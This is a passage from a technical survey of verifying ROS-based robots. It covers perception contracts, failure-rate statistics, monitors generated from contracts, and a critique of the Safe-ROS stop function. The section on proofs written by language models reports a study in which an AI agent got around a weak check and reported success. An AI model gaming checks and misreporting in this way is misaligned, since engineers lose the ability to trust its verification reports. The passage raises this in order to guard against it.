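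The formula for reaching the destinations is weaker than its description, that all robots eventually arrive, because it requires only one possible run in which they do. The printed specification also stops the model checker once it finds such a run, whereas ruling out collisions requires exploring every run. Trinh and colleagues report exploring all the states in the safe cases, so they presumably checked for collisions separately.

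Their list of correspondences between ROS 2 and Rebeca omits the executor, the delivery settings and callback execution times. The model would therefore probably miss a collision caused by a slow path search that delays the processing of a laser scan.

The method can handle somewhat larger systems. With ten robots on a 100 × 100 grid and paths confined to a 50 × 50 area, the model had 434,615 states. More robots or longer paths exhausted the laptop's 16 GB of memory, mainly because every state stores each robot's full path.

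### Timing terms in a contract

A contract can include the results of these analyses if it has four more terms. The examples are for the invented rover's stop callback, which now reads laser scans.

| Term | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Shortest and longest time between messages | A scan arrives every 90 to 110 ms |
| Deadline | Longest time between two stated events | The brake command leaves within 50 ms of the scan's arrival |
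| Maximum message age | How old the data may be when the callback uses it | 150 ms |
| Queue length | How many messages can wait, and which to discard | One scan, which a newer scan replaces |

The receiver's design assumes that the time between the sender's messages stays within two limits. The lower limit protects the receiver from overload, and the upper limit lets it detect that the sender has failed. A missing message doesn't trigger a subscription callback, so the receiver needs a timer to detect the failure. That timer can run late or skip a cycle if it shares an executor with long callbacks.

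The deadline replaces "eventually" in the guarantee. If the first component in a chain responds within *d*₁, message delivery takes at most *m*, and the second component responds within *d*₂, the whole chain responds within *d*₁ + *m* + *d*₂. The stop callback may take 865 ms on the shared executor, so it isn't guaranteed to meet its 50 ms deadline there. It can meet the deadline if it has its own executor and processor core.

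The joining rule assumes that outputs persist. A maximum age limits this assumption by excluding stored messages that are too old. Checking a message's age requires a timestamp from the moment of measurement and, if the nodes run on different computers, synchronized clocks.

A component that combines two inputs also needs a limit on the difference between their ages. In ROS 2, the ExactTime filter pairs messages with identical timestamps, and ApproximateTime accepts a small difference. LatestTime combines the newest message from each topic, however far apart their timestamps are, so it could still pair the Jackal's position at waypoint 5 with the radiation status from waypoint 4.

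The right queue length depends on what the messages mean. For laser scans, a queue of one helps satisfy the age limit. For inspection commands, the contract should require a queue long enough to keep every command. The engineer can check the length with UPPAAL's overflow query.

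## Testing perception and navigation against a contract

A camera image can arrive on time and still give the robot wrong information. The route planner of Cardoso and colleagues relies on a detector that must report every real obstacle. They expected engineers to check the detector by testing, because it may contain a learned component. A proof would need a formal description of every image that a camera could record of an obstacle at a given point, in any light and from any angle, and nobody has one. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) observe in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that "the car stays in its lane" is an easy requirement to write, but that it is hard to define a lane by the brightness of pixels.

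Tools can prove some properties of neural networks, such as local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image leave the network's output the same or similar. Such a proof covers slight variations of images the engineer already has, but it doesn't show that the original output was right. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) models how an image changes with the robot's state, and uses the model to calculate which states the robot could reach. That proof covers the geometric changes in the model, but covering glare or dust would require a separate model.

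Engineers therefore replace "every obstacle is detected" with a weaker guarantee. The table gives three kinds, with invented values for a rover that must avoid drums.

| Guarantee | Example | Use in the rest of the verification |
|---|---|---|
| Error bound within stated conditions | In normal lighting, the estimated distance to a drum is wrong by at most 10 cm | Added to the stopping distance in a motion proof |
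| Failure rate | The detector misses a drum on at most 1 approach in 1,000 | A probability in a PRISM model |
| Region of safe estimates | Every estimate is one on which the controller still stops in time | A condition in a proof about the controller |

Nobody can prove these of a learned detector either, but each is precise enough to test.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract defines a region of safe estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe it as a function *M* that assigns a set of permitted estimates to each true state of the robot. Let *R* be a set of safe states in which the controller could keep the robot forever if perception were perfect. The contract must meet two conditions:

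- **Conformance:** In every state in *R* and every environment the contract covers, the estimate that the perception software produces is in the permitted set.
- **Correctness:** If the robot is in *R* and the controller acts on any permitted estimate, the robot's next state is also in *R*.

Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the equations of motion, but they can only test conformance. If both conditions hold, a robot that starts in *R* never leaves it.

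The permitted error depends on the situation. A car in the middle of its lane can safely misjudge its position by more than a car at the edge can. Hsieh and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions. In each region, they use regression to find the network's typical bias, then calculate the largest circle of safe estimates around the biased value. This makes the contract correct by construction, but they must still measure how many of the network's real estimates fall inside the circle.

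*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) allows more complicated shapes. A learning program proposes a contract, and a solver searches for an estimate that the contract permits but that would take the car out of *R*. The program revises the contract until the solver finds no such estimate.

The test used a simulated electric car that finds lane markings with the neural network LaneNet. The training data consisted of 24,144 pairs, each containing the car's true position and heading and LaneNet's estimate of them, from three types of road in two lighting conditions. The data were divided into 40 regions, 30 of which contained only safe estimates. When the car's speed was constant and the contracts depended only on the estimation error, the program found a contract for all 30 safe regions and for 8 of the other 10.

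One printed contract applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the centre and turned slightly towards it. If LaneNet estimates the heading correctly, the contract allows it to overestimate the distance to the centre by any amount, presumably because the car then only steers back harder. It also allows underestimates of up to 16 cm, or up to 41 cm when the car is near the outer edge of that range. A single error bound for all states would forbid many harmless errors.

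Astorga and colleagues then simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds, each with at least 400 pairs. In the safe regions, the contracts correctly classified 99.91% of the pairs as safe or unsafe, compared with 79.59% in the unsafe regions. These percentages measure the contracts, not LaneNet, since a dangerous estimate that the contract rejects counts as a correct classification. The solver had already checked that permitted estimates are safe, so most of the mistakes should be false alarms. When the car is at the edge of the road and facing away from the centre, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives the car off the road.

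### A table of probabilities in place of the camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses failure rates instead. It studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The researchers grouped positions into five categories and headings into three, ran the network on 11,108 images, and counted how often it mistook each category for another. These frequencies replaced the camera and the network in a model that the PRISM model checker uses to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees.

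TaxiNet correctly classified 62.39% of positions and 69.99% of headings. The researchers added a check that rejects an image when the network's internal values match a pattern associated with errors. On the 82.1% of images that the check accepted, accuracy rose to 65.78% for position and 76% for heading, and PRISM calculated lower probabilities of both failures.

The PRISM model draws an independent error at every step. Consecutive images look alike, so real errors are likely to persist. TaxiNet mistook a position on the far left for the centre in 38% of cases. The probability of five such mistakes in a row is 0.8% if the errors are independent, but could be close to 38% if the same patch of glare causes all five. Păsăreanu and colleagues state a related assumption, that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution.

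### Finding safe conditions and correcting estimates

Some recent work looks for the conditions in which a perception contract holds. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for an aircraft that lands by camera. The algorithm starts with a range of lighting conditions and fits a contract to sampled images. If it can't prove that the aircraft converges on its approach path, it narrows the range and tries again. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had already identified a low sun as one condition that could make such a system unsafe.

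The definition of the contract requires every estimate to conform, but the 2025 algorithm fits the contract to a chosen share of the samples. The aircraft's approach to landing lasts about 230 seconds. If it made one estimate a second and each had an independent 99% chance of conforming, every estimate would conform in only about one landing in ten. The proof doesn't cover the other landings, though a single nonconforming estimate may do no harm.

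These contracts can also correct perception while the robot runs. The robot doesn't know its true state, so it has to work out from the estimate what that state could be. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) assigns an error bound to each perceived value. If a detector places a drum 1.2 m away and may be wrong by up to 0.3 m, the controller can act as if the drum were 0.9 m away. Miao and colleagues similarly calculate the set of states that could have produced an estimate and choose actions for the riskiest one.

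They tried this in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the uncorrected car had violated its safety requirement. The corrected car stayed safe in 33 of them (73%) and took 2.8% longer on average to complete the task. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the calculated sets sometimes left out the true state. Since the uncorrected car had failed in all 45 scenarios, the 73% measures how often the correction prevents a violation, not how often the corrected car is safe in general.

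### How many trials a failure rate needs

If a component fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, since a component with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing *n* trials without a failure.

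An engineer therefore needs about 3,000 failure-free trials to show that a detector fails at most once in 1,000 trials. Each failure raises the number of trials needed. The table also gives the bounds for 47 trials, the number in the Jackal's navigation test.

| Failures observed | Upper bound after 47 trials | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 9.7% | about 4,700 |
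| 2 | 12.8% | about 6,300 |

TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the PRISM model gives this error a probability of 0. By the same arithmetic, the images support only an upper bound of 0.14%.

### The 47 navigation runs

To test Navigation, Luckcuck and colleagues sent the simulated Jackal to random places in the waste store and measured how far its true position was from each goal. They had configured move_base with a tolerance of 25 cm "in the x and y coordinates".

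| Result of the 47 runs | Published value |
|---|---|
| Mean distance from the goal | 21.4 cm |
| Standard deviation | 4 mm |
| Smallest distance | 8 cm |
| Largest distance | 43 cm |

They concluded that Navigation meets its contract because a typical error of 21 cm is within the 25 cm tolerance. But the tolerance applies to every run, and individual runs can be far above 25 cm even when the mean is below it. In the worst run, the rover stopped 43 cm away. That exceeds the limit even if the contract allows an error of 25 cm along each axis, which would permit a distance of up to about 35 cm, the diagonal of a 25 cm square.

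The published standard deviation can't be right either. The largest and smallest distances differ from the mean by 21.6 cm and 13.4 cm. Even if the other 45 runs had all ended at the mean, these two would give a standard deviation of about 3.7 cm. The intended figure may have been 4 cm, which would fit if most of the other runs ended within a centimetre or two of the mean. If so, the paper's claim that the rover nearly always stops about 21 cm from its goal is correct, but the 43 cm run is still a failure. The data are public, so a reader could recalculate the figure.

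The paper doesn't discuss the bad run. One possible explanation is that move_base checks for arrival using the estimated position, while the researchers measured the true one. On the generous reading, an 8 cm error in Localisation would explain the difference. The rover might also have rolled on after move_base reported success, or move_base might have abandoned the goal and reported failure. These explanations would place the fault in different components.

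The printed contract couldn't settle the question, because it requires the estimated position to equal the goal exactly. It also refers to the estimated position and the arrival report, neither of which appears in the results. Such runs could test a contract that requires, for example, that when Navigation reports an arrival, the rover's true position is within 25 cm of the goal in at least 99% of drives. Supporting this at 95% confidence would take about 300 drives without a failure.

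With one failure in 47 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.7%. The published figures show only that there was at least one failure, so the true bound may be higher. At a rate of 9.7%, a rover that drives to 12 waypoints would miss at least one in 71% of missions. At the observed rate of 1 in 47, it would miss at least one in 23% of missions.

### Independent trials and representative conditions

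These bounds are valid only if the result of one trial doesn't affect or predict the result of another. A camera that records ten images a second produces 3,000 images in five minutes, but they are not 3,000 independent trials because they show nearly the same scene. The 800 drives by Astorga and colleagues contain at least 320,000 pairs, but a claim about whole drives has at most 800 independent trials. If none of the drives had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.4% per drive.

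In the Jackal test, runs might not be independent if each started where the previous one ended, since an error in Localisation could carry over. Repeating a run from the same start to the same goal would add little information, because the simulated sensors have no random noise. The software must also stay the same throughout, because if an engineer fixes a fault after run 40, the first 40 runs were tests of a different program.

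Each kind of situation must also appear in the trials about as often as it will in the robot's real work. Luckcuck and colleagues chose destinations at random from the accessible parts of the store, while the mission has 12 fixed waypoints. If most of the waypoints are close to drums, where there is less room to manoeuvre, trials with random destinations could overestimate how well Navigation performs. A bound for the whole store can also hide a weakness in one condition. If 300 of 3,000 failure-free trials took place in dim light, the upper bound for dim light alone is 1%, ten times the overall bound.

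Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, show that a high success rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold when perception errors change. They simulated an agent that moves to a waypoint using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. Under the original conditions, it succeeded in all 1,000 runs, which gave a 99% confidence interval of 99.47% to 100% for its success rate. When they shifted the estimates by 2.45 units on a map 12 units wide, the success rate fell to 50.5%. With a shift of 3 units, it fell to 2.5%.

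Their method compares the estimation errors in a new environment with those assumed in the model, and calculates the probability that the model still applies. This probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the original conditions and zero after each of the shifts. These results leave out smaller shifts, which the researchers could not clearly classify. The probability is also a median over all the agent's possible positions, so it can be high even if the model is wrong for nearly half of them.

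## Connecting verified models to the code that runs

The 47 navigation runs tested the Jackal's actual software. A proof is often about a model instead, so it supports a claim about the robot only if the running program behaves like the model. The table lists four ways to connect the model and the program, from weakest to strongest.

| Connection | What the engineer still has to trust |
|---|---|
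| A programmer translates the model by hand | The whole translation, and the compiler |
| Software generates the program from the model | The generator, any code it leaves to the programmer, and the compiler |
| A tool checks the program itself | The tool, its stand-in for the program's surroundings, and the compiler or interpreter |
| A verified compiler translates the checked program | The formal descriptions of the programming language and the processor, the proof checker, and the hardware |

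All four also depend on a correct specification and on the unverified code around the program, such as sensor drivers.

### Translating by hand

The Jackal's Dafny agent must be translated by hand before it can run as a ROS node, and verifying the design doesn't prevent mistakes in the translation. For example, Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, has a formal specification, but Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in programs based on it. Antithesis sells testing services, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

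Testing can catch many translation errors if the model is small. Under the Dafny agent's contract, a decision depends on the rover's position, the radiation colour, whether the rover has inspected the current waypoint, and whether the wheels are ready. That gives 13 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 156 combinations, which is few enough to test them all on the new node.

Such a test would still miss faults in how the node communicates. *ROSTrans* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 108 tasks in which language models translate code from ROS 1 to ROS 2. Many errors appear only when the translated nodes run and exchange messages, so the benchmark's tests launch the nodes and use their topics, services and actions.

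### Generating the program

RoboTool can generate C++ from a RoboChart state machine. *From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers* (Li, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of an early version on simulated swarms. In one task, 20 robots had to gather in a cluster, and in another they had to move together towards a beacon. All ten trials of each task succeeded.

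The later generator translates states, transitions, clocks and operations into C++ classes. The resulting program repeatedly reads the sensors, runs the state machine until no transition is possible, and sets the motors. The generator supports only one controller with one state machine, although states can contain other states. The programmer still has to write the code that connects the platform's events and operations to real sensors and motors. For the Jackal, this would include the code for `move` and `arrived`.

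RoboChart's developers used this generator for a robot that explores an area, avoids obstacles and stops at a charging station or on command. The model checker FDR found that an early design could use an outdated odometer reading to decide whether the robot was stuck. After they corrected this, the design met all four of their requirements. They then ran the generated program in simulation and on two kinds of small wheeled robot.

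The physical robots had a problem that the model could not represent. Infrared light from the beacon marking the charging station disturbed their proximity sensors, so they steered around obstacles that weren't there. The developers had to filter the readings and set the turning time separately for the simulation and each type of robot. Similarly, the proof that the robot stops on command covers only the software's call to the stop operation, not how long the wheels keep turning.

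The developers have not proved that the generator is correct, but they recorded the robot's states and events and used FDR to confirm that the model allows each recorded sequence. This check can expose a generator error only if the error affects one of the recorded runs.

*A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* describes a generator for the ROS parts of a program, which RoboTool doesn't generate. It takes a model of the architecture and writes a base class for each node, with the right topics, parameters and delivery settings. Programmers put their algorithms in separate files, which the generator doesn't overwrite when the model changes. Generating the base classes prevents mismatched topic names, but the algorithms still need to be verified separately.

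### Generating a supervisor from its requirements

Conner and colleagues generate the decision-making program directly from requirements in temporal logic. The result, a supervisor, starts activities such as motion planning and chooses the next one when it receives a report of success or failure. Before their software produces executable code, an auditor explores the supervisor's states and looks for three kinds of defect:

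- steps that break the protocol for starting activities and receiving their results;
- deadlocks;
- traps, which are states from which the supervisor can no longer reach its goal.

The researchers compared several ways of writing the requirements in six cases, including a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter. Only one way of expressing what should happen after a failed attempt produced executable supervisors in every case, with either of two encodings of the activities. Another produced some supervisors with traps.

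Conner and colleagues prove that the auditor finds all defects of these three kinds, under stated assumptions about its search. They also flew a real quadcopter with the generated supervisors. But the audit cannot check whether the reports of success or failure are true.

### Checking and compiling the program itself

AJPF avoids translation errors by running the Jackal's actual agent program, but it replaces the code that links the agent to ROS. Verifiers also exist for C, the language of much low-level robot software. The programmer writes the required properties as annotations in the code, and a tool such as Frama-C tries to prove that the code satisfies them.

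An ordinary compiler could still introduce an error after such a check. A verified compiler comes with a proof that the machine code behaves like the source program. CompCert is a verified compiler for C, and VeriPhy provides a similar guarantee for motion monitors. Neither guarantee covers whether a sensor driver supplies the right distance.

### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

The best evidence about where these connections fail comes from outside robotics. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that store or process data on several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof about its actual implementation. The researchers reviewed the code, tested it with faulty networks and files, and found 16 bugs.

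| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified program and the operating system | 11 | A server assumed that it would receive each request in one piece, and crashed when it received part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries installed, a tool accepted incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification didn't rule out carrying out a duplicated request twice |
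| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues had looked specifically for protocol bugs during more than eight months of work, so the verification seems to have worked well for the part it covered, especially since mature unverified systems have many such bugs. The faulty interface code was typically only a few hundred lines long. The researchers built a testing tool for these interfaces that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, though they designed it with those bugs in mind.

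The study covers three research prototypes, so its proportions may not apply to robots. But some of the mistaken assumptions have counterparts in robots. One storage system relied on the network to deliver every message, so a single lost message could permanently hide an update from users. The Jackal's agent relies on a similar assumption when it records a waypoint as inspected right after sending the command. The Java program that links this agent to ROS is also the kind of interface code in which Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs.

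Direct evidence from robots is more anecdotal. The exploration robot's false obstacles fit the pattern, since the fault was in the sensor readings, not the verified state machine. One case can't show how common such faults are, but it supports testing the interfaces of a verified component as thoroughly as those of an unverified one.

### Monitors generated from contracts

A runtime monitor partly avoids the problem of connecting a model to the program, because it checks messages from the program itself. VANDA translates each guarantee in an RCL contract into a formula in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) and writes a configuration file that lists the topics to watch. ROSMonitoring uses this file to create a monitor node that subscribes to the topics. The node sends each message to a separate program, the oracle, which checks it against the formulas. If a message violates a formula, the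 monitor publishes an error.

VANDA turns an implication into a choice: either the condition is false or the required result is true. For guarantee 2, which requires the agent to inspect an uninspected waypoint, the formula is:

`(¬at(x, y) ∨ ¬wayP(x, y, i) ∨ inspected(i)) ∨ command(inspect, i)`

If the rover is at (*x*, *y*), that point is waypoint *i*, and the rover hasn't already inspected *i*, then the command is to inspect *i*. An asterisk after the complete formula makes the oracle repeat the check for each message.

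The monitor needed information that the agent didn't publish, such as the agent's belief about which waypoint the rover had reached. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore added code that publishes these beliefs on a topic. They state that this doesn't change the agent's behaviour. However, if the agent wrongly believes the rover is at waypoint 4, a monitor that relies on this belief will miss the error and accept the command to inspect waypoint 4.

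### Comparing the printed monitors with the contract

Only one of the agent's three printed monitor formulas matches its guarantee.

| Guarantee | What the contract requires | What the monitor formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After a safe inspection, move to the next waypoint, or to the exit if there is none | At any waypoint with a green status, move to some waypoint |
| 2 | Inspect a waypoint that the rover has not inspected | The same |
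| 3 | If there is danger or no next waypoint, move to the exit | If the status is not green, move to the exit |

The third formula omits the case in which there is no next waypoint. This omission hides the fault in the original contract, which would otherwise make the monitor report a violation whenever the agent did anything except return to the exit. But it also means no formula requires the rover to return after it inspects waypoint 12.

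The first formula causes false alarms of its own because it omits the condition that the rover has inspected the waypoint. When the rover arrives at waypoint 4, which is green and uninspected, the second formula requires an inspection and the first requires a move. If one message contains the position, colour and command, even a correct agent violates one of them. The first formula also doesn't relate the next waypoint's number to the current one, so it would accept a jump from waypoint 4 to waypoint 9.

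None of VANDA's published translation rules removes a condition, so someone may have simplified these formulas by hand. The formulas also check one message at a time, which makes them stricter than a contract that says "eventually". If the agent's new command appears one message after the rover's arrival, the monitor reports a violation.

The third formula does have one useful feature. It treats every status except "green" as dangerous, including a misspelt or unknown word.

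An engineer can find errors like these by testing each generated monitor on one recording that it should accept and another that it should reject. These tests would also show what the monitor's output means. Luckcuck and colleagues treat "false" as a violation in their main text but as no violation in a footnote, and a rover programmed to stop on the wrong output would stop whenever it behaved correctly.

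### Why VANDA leaves out the assumptions

VANDA generates monitors for guarantees but not for assumptions. When one component supplies another's input, the rules for combining contracts require the supplier's guarantee to imply the receiver's assumption. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore argue that a monitor for the guarantee should detect bad input, and that also monitoring the assumption would only add work.

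This reasoning doesn't cover inputs from the physical world. The radiation sensor component assumes that its reading is at least 0. If a broken sensor always returns −1, none of the three colour rules applies, so the component can report green without violating its guarantee. The rover could then drive through a contaminated area without this monitor raising an alarm. The monitor in the Curiosity study would have caught the fault because it checked for negative readings.

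Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that monitors for such assumptions would help separate failures of the environment from failures of the software, and suggest adding them to VANDA in future.

### What monitoring costs

Luckcuck and colleagues timed the Jackal's mission with and without monitors, averaged the results over 30 runs, and describe the difference as negligible. In this mission, the rover found dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and returned to the door, so the test didn't cover the full route of 12 waypoints.

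The result is plausible because driving takes far longer than checking a message, but this also makes total mission time a poor measure of delays in individual decisions. A monitor that delayed each decision by 50 ms would add well under a second to this mission, although 50 ms could matter for an emergency stop. The Jackal's monitors only observed messages, which avoids most such delays.

Percentages can also exaggerate a slowdown. Luckcuck and colleagues mention another tool, RoboSC, that makes the average control cycle about 957% longer, but this adds only 33.5 microseconds, a delay that would matter to few robots.

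### Blocking unsafe actions

*ROSMonitoring in Action* extends monitoring to ROS 2 actions, and its monitors can also intervene. A monitor responds to a forbidden goal with a rejection, because the node that sent the goal would keep waiting for an answer if the monitor just discarded it. If the receiving node has already accepted the goal, the monitor requests a cancellation instead.

The researchers tested this on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. The navigation software Nav2 doesn't know whether the arm is folded, and the arm software MoveIt 2 doesn't know whether the robot is driving. The monitor follows both and enforces three rules:

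- Driving may begin only if the arm is in one of two compact positions.
- The arm may not begin a new movement while the robot is driving.
- The gripper may not begin to open while the robot is driving.

In one test, the robot carried a box and received a command to open its gripper after driving two metres. It dropped the box when running without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept the gripper closed and continued to its destination. In another test, the monitor blocked an arm movement. Neither test included a request to drive with the arm extended, so the researchers didn't show the first rule blocking anything.

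The rules also leave a gap that lets the arm extend while the robot drives. Suppose the arm is folded and receives a command to extend, and the robot receives a command to drive before the arm has noticeably moved. The monitor allows the arm command because the robot isn't driving yet, and it allows the drive command because the arm is still folded. The first rule should also require that no arm movement is in progress, which the monitor could track the same way it tracks driving.

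Blocking adds more delay than observing because the monitor waits for the oracle's answer before it forwards a message. In a benchmark of very short calculations, monitoring made the median run 6.52 times slower. With one pair of communicating programs, it added about 5 to 8 ms per action. Longer results and more progress messages increase this delay. The benchmark's oracle approved everything without checking a real rule, so these figures don't include the time needed to check one.

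A delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters for a five-metre drive, but a request to cancel the drive also passes through the monitor, so an engineer should include the delay in the robot's stopping time. A crashed oracle might block such a request altogether. Because the monitor is now part of the control software, it needs verification too.

### Proofs written by language models

In 2020, Cardoso and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify the Curiosity simulation's C++ and Python code. Language models have since made proofs much easier to write. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models had to write programs and prove that they met formal specifications. They succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 26.8% in the proof language Lean. The Verus result is probably more relevant to robot software than the Dafny result, because proofs in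 Verus must also account for details such as integer overflow.

Later systems can handle much harder proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes one that proved all 217 lemmas in a safety proof for Rust's standard libraries, including code that lets several threads share data. A small, trusted program checks every step, so accepting a proof doesn't require trusting the language model. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) applies the same approach to a compiler. This work could eventually make verified compilation available for more languages.

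Results for C are more mixed. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) found that rule-based tools produced more reliable annotations than language models. A few months later, *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gave models information about the program's structure and let them revise their annotations after failed proofs. This raised the share of fully proved programs by between 24.7% and 51.7%, depending on the model, compared with giving the model only the code.

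*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) is the closest of these examples to robot firmware. In it, AI agents wrote and proved security software that runs without an operating system. The proofs ruled out whole classes of fault, including memory errors. However, one encoder passed despite being correct for only one set of parameters, and in another case an agent got around a weak check and reported success. An engineer should therefore settle the specification in advance and run the final check separately from the agent that wrote the proof.

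The Jackal's Dafny agent has the same weakness. Its first guarantee allows a move to any waypoint, so a language model could write an agent that skips half the store and still prove the guarantee. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) presents a ten-step process that reduces this risk by combining machine-written specifications and proofs with tests and human review.

None of these studies measures the effort needed to verify a complete ROS robot. The effort saved is probably greatest for a decision-making component written in a language with a good verifier, and smaller for existing C++ and Python nodes. Proof-writing was only a small part of the difficulty with the Jackal's agent, since Dafny's prover automated most of it. Someone still had to decide what the agent should do at a red waypoint and ensure its commands reached the wheels.

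## Checking whether the component results support the system claim

The claim that a robot stops before it hits an obstacle depends on almost every component, so a gap between any two component results can defeat it. Benjumea and colleagues designed the Safe-ROS architecture for nuclear inspection robots. It is a good case to study because they applied a model checker, a program verifier, simulation and laboratory tests to a single kind of stop, and printed much of the code.

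### The stopping function in Safe-ROS

The robot is a Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled vehicle. Its control system uses the ROS 1 package move_base to drive between inspection points. A separate safety system monitors for hazards and can override the control system. So far it has one safety instrumented function, an industrial term for a function that acts to prevent or limit a hazardous event. This one requires the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

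A stop happens in five stages:

1. A laser scanner measures the distances to nearby objects, and ROS nodes publish them as a scan.
2. A Java program outside ROS finds the shortest distance in the scan. If it is below 0.05 m, the program gives a GWENDOLEN agent the belief *too_close*.
3. This belief triggers the agent's only plan, `+too_close: {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped`. The agent requests a stop and then adds the belief *stopped*.
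4. The request reaches a Python node, the interceptor, which normally passes move_base's velocity commands on to the wheels. It now replaces them with zero.
5. The wheels brake.

Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to check the agent against this property:

□(B *too_close* ⇒ ♢B *stopped*)

They also wrote a Dafny model of the interceptor with one yes-or-no variable, `stop_requested`, and proved three facts about it:

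- The variable is false when the program starts.
- After a message from the agent, the variable has the same value as the message.
- When a velocity command arrives, the output is zero if the variable is true, and the unchanged command otherwise.

In simulation, the robot had to visit three points in a nuclear waste store and return. The agent often stopped it, even after the researchers adjusted move_base to keep its paths away from obstacles. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. The researchers do not report how many stops they observed or how far from the obstacles the robot stopped.

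Only these tests cover the scanner, the Java program, the messages and the brakes. AJPF covers the agent's plan, and Dafny covers a model of the interceptor.

### The meaning of "stopped"

The requirement allows no delay, but the AJPF property uses "eventually", which allows a delay of any length. Both versions appear on the poster *Towards Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Robots* (Benjumea, Dennis and Farrell, 2025). They differ because AJPF cannot express time limits. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extracting the agent's code to check its timing with another tool.

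The property also replaces a fact about the robot with the agent's belief. The agent adds the belief *stopped* itself, whether or not the wheels stop, so it would satisfy the property even if a programmer deleted `stop_moving` from the plan.

Gwendolen's rules make the belief *stopped* even less informative. *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) specifies that when an action fails in a plan triggered by a belief, the agent continues with the next step. The agent would therefore add *stopped* even if it detected that its request had failed. A belief that the agent adds itself also remains until a plan deletes it, and this agent has no plan that deletes *stopped*. After the first stop, *stopped* is true for the rest of the mission, so the agent satisfies the property at every later obstacle without doing anything.

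The chassis would be a better source for the belief *stopped*, since it reports its actual speed every 20 ms, according to AgileX Robotics' *SCOUTMINI User Manual* (2020). The Java program could add *stopped* when this speed is zero and remove it when the robot moves again. The AJPF property could then be □(B *too_close* ⇒ ♢A *stop_moving*), which at least requires the agent to request a stop. Other evidence would have to show that the request works.

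### A model-checking result that may be vacuous

The printed part of the verification environment generates *stopped* at random but never generates *too_close*. If the full environment never generates *too_close* either, the first half of the property is never true, so even an agent with no plans would satisfy the property.

Dennis (2024), in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, recommends identifying every perception that affects the agent and generating each of them at random. For this agent, the only one is *too_close*, because *stopped* triggers no plan. The printed environment includes *stopped* but omits *too_close*.

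An engineer can test for vacuity by using AJPF to check □¬B *too_close*. If this formula holds, the original result provides no evidence about stopping. If the formula doesn't hold, the engineer should remove the plan and repeat the original check, which ought to fail.

### The interceptor's proof and the deployed node

The Dafny model and the description of the deployed node differ on when the robot may move again. In the model, only a "false" message clears a stop, but Benjumea and colleagues write that the real node resumes normal driving when it receives no new stop requests. The model has no notion of time, so it cannot represent a node that waits for requests to end.

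The difference matters because the printed Java code sends only "true". The agent also reacts only when it gains the belief *too_close*, so it sends no further requests while an obstacle stays within the threshold. The printed agent would therefore produce two very different results:

| Version of the interceptor | What happens after a stop |
|---|---|
| Dafny model | The robot never moves again |
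| Node described in the text | The robot drives on, even if the obstacle is still there |

The full program may avoid both outcomes, for example by repeating its requests. An engineer could test this by holding an obstacle in front of the robot for a minute and then removing it.

The proof also doesn't cover the age of the command that the interceptor forwards when driving resumes. The forum post *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi* describes how a network delay can make a velocity command arrive when it is no longer safe to carry out. A timeout usually misses this fault because messages are still arriving.

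Another mismatch is that the model represents a velocity command as three whole numbers, whereas a ROS command has six decimal numbers, three for straight motion and three for rotation. A programmer who followed the model literally might set only the first three to zero and leave the robot turning. The Scout Mini can turn on the spot, and because its body is 61.5 cm long and 58 cm wide, its corners then swing about 13 cm beyond where its sides had been.

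### Whether 5 cm is enough

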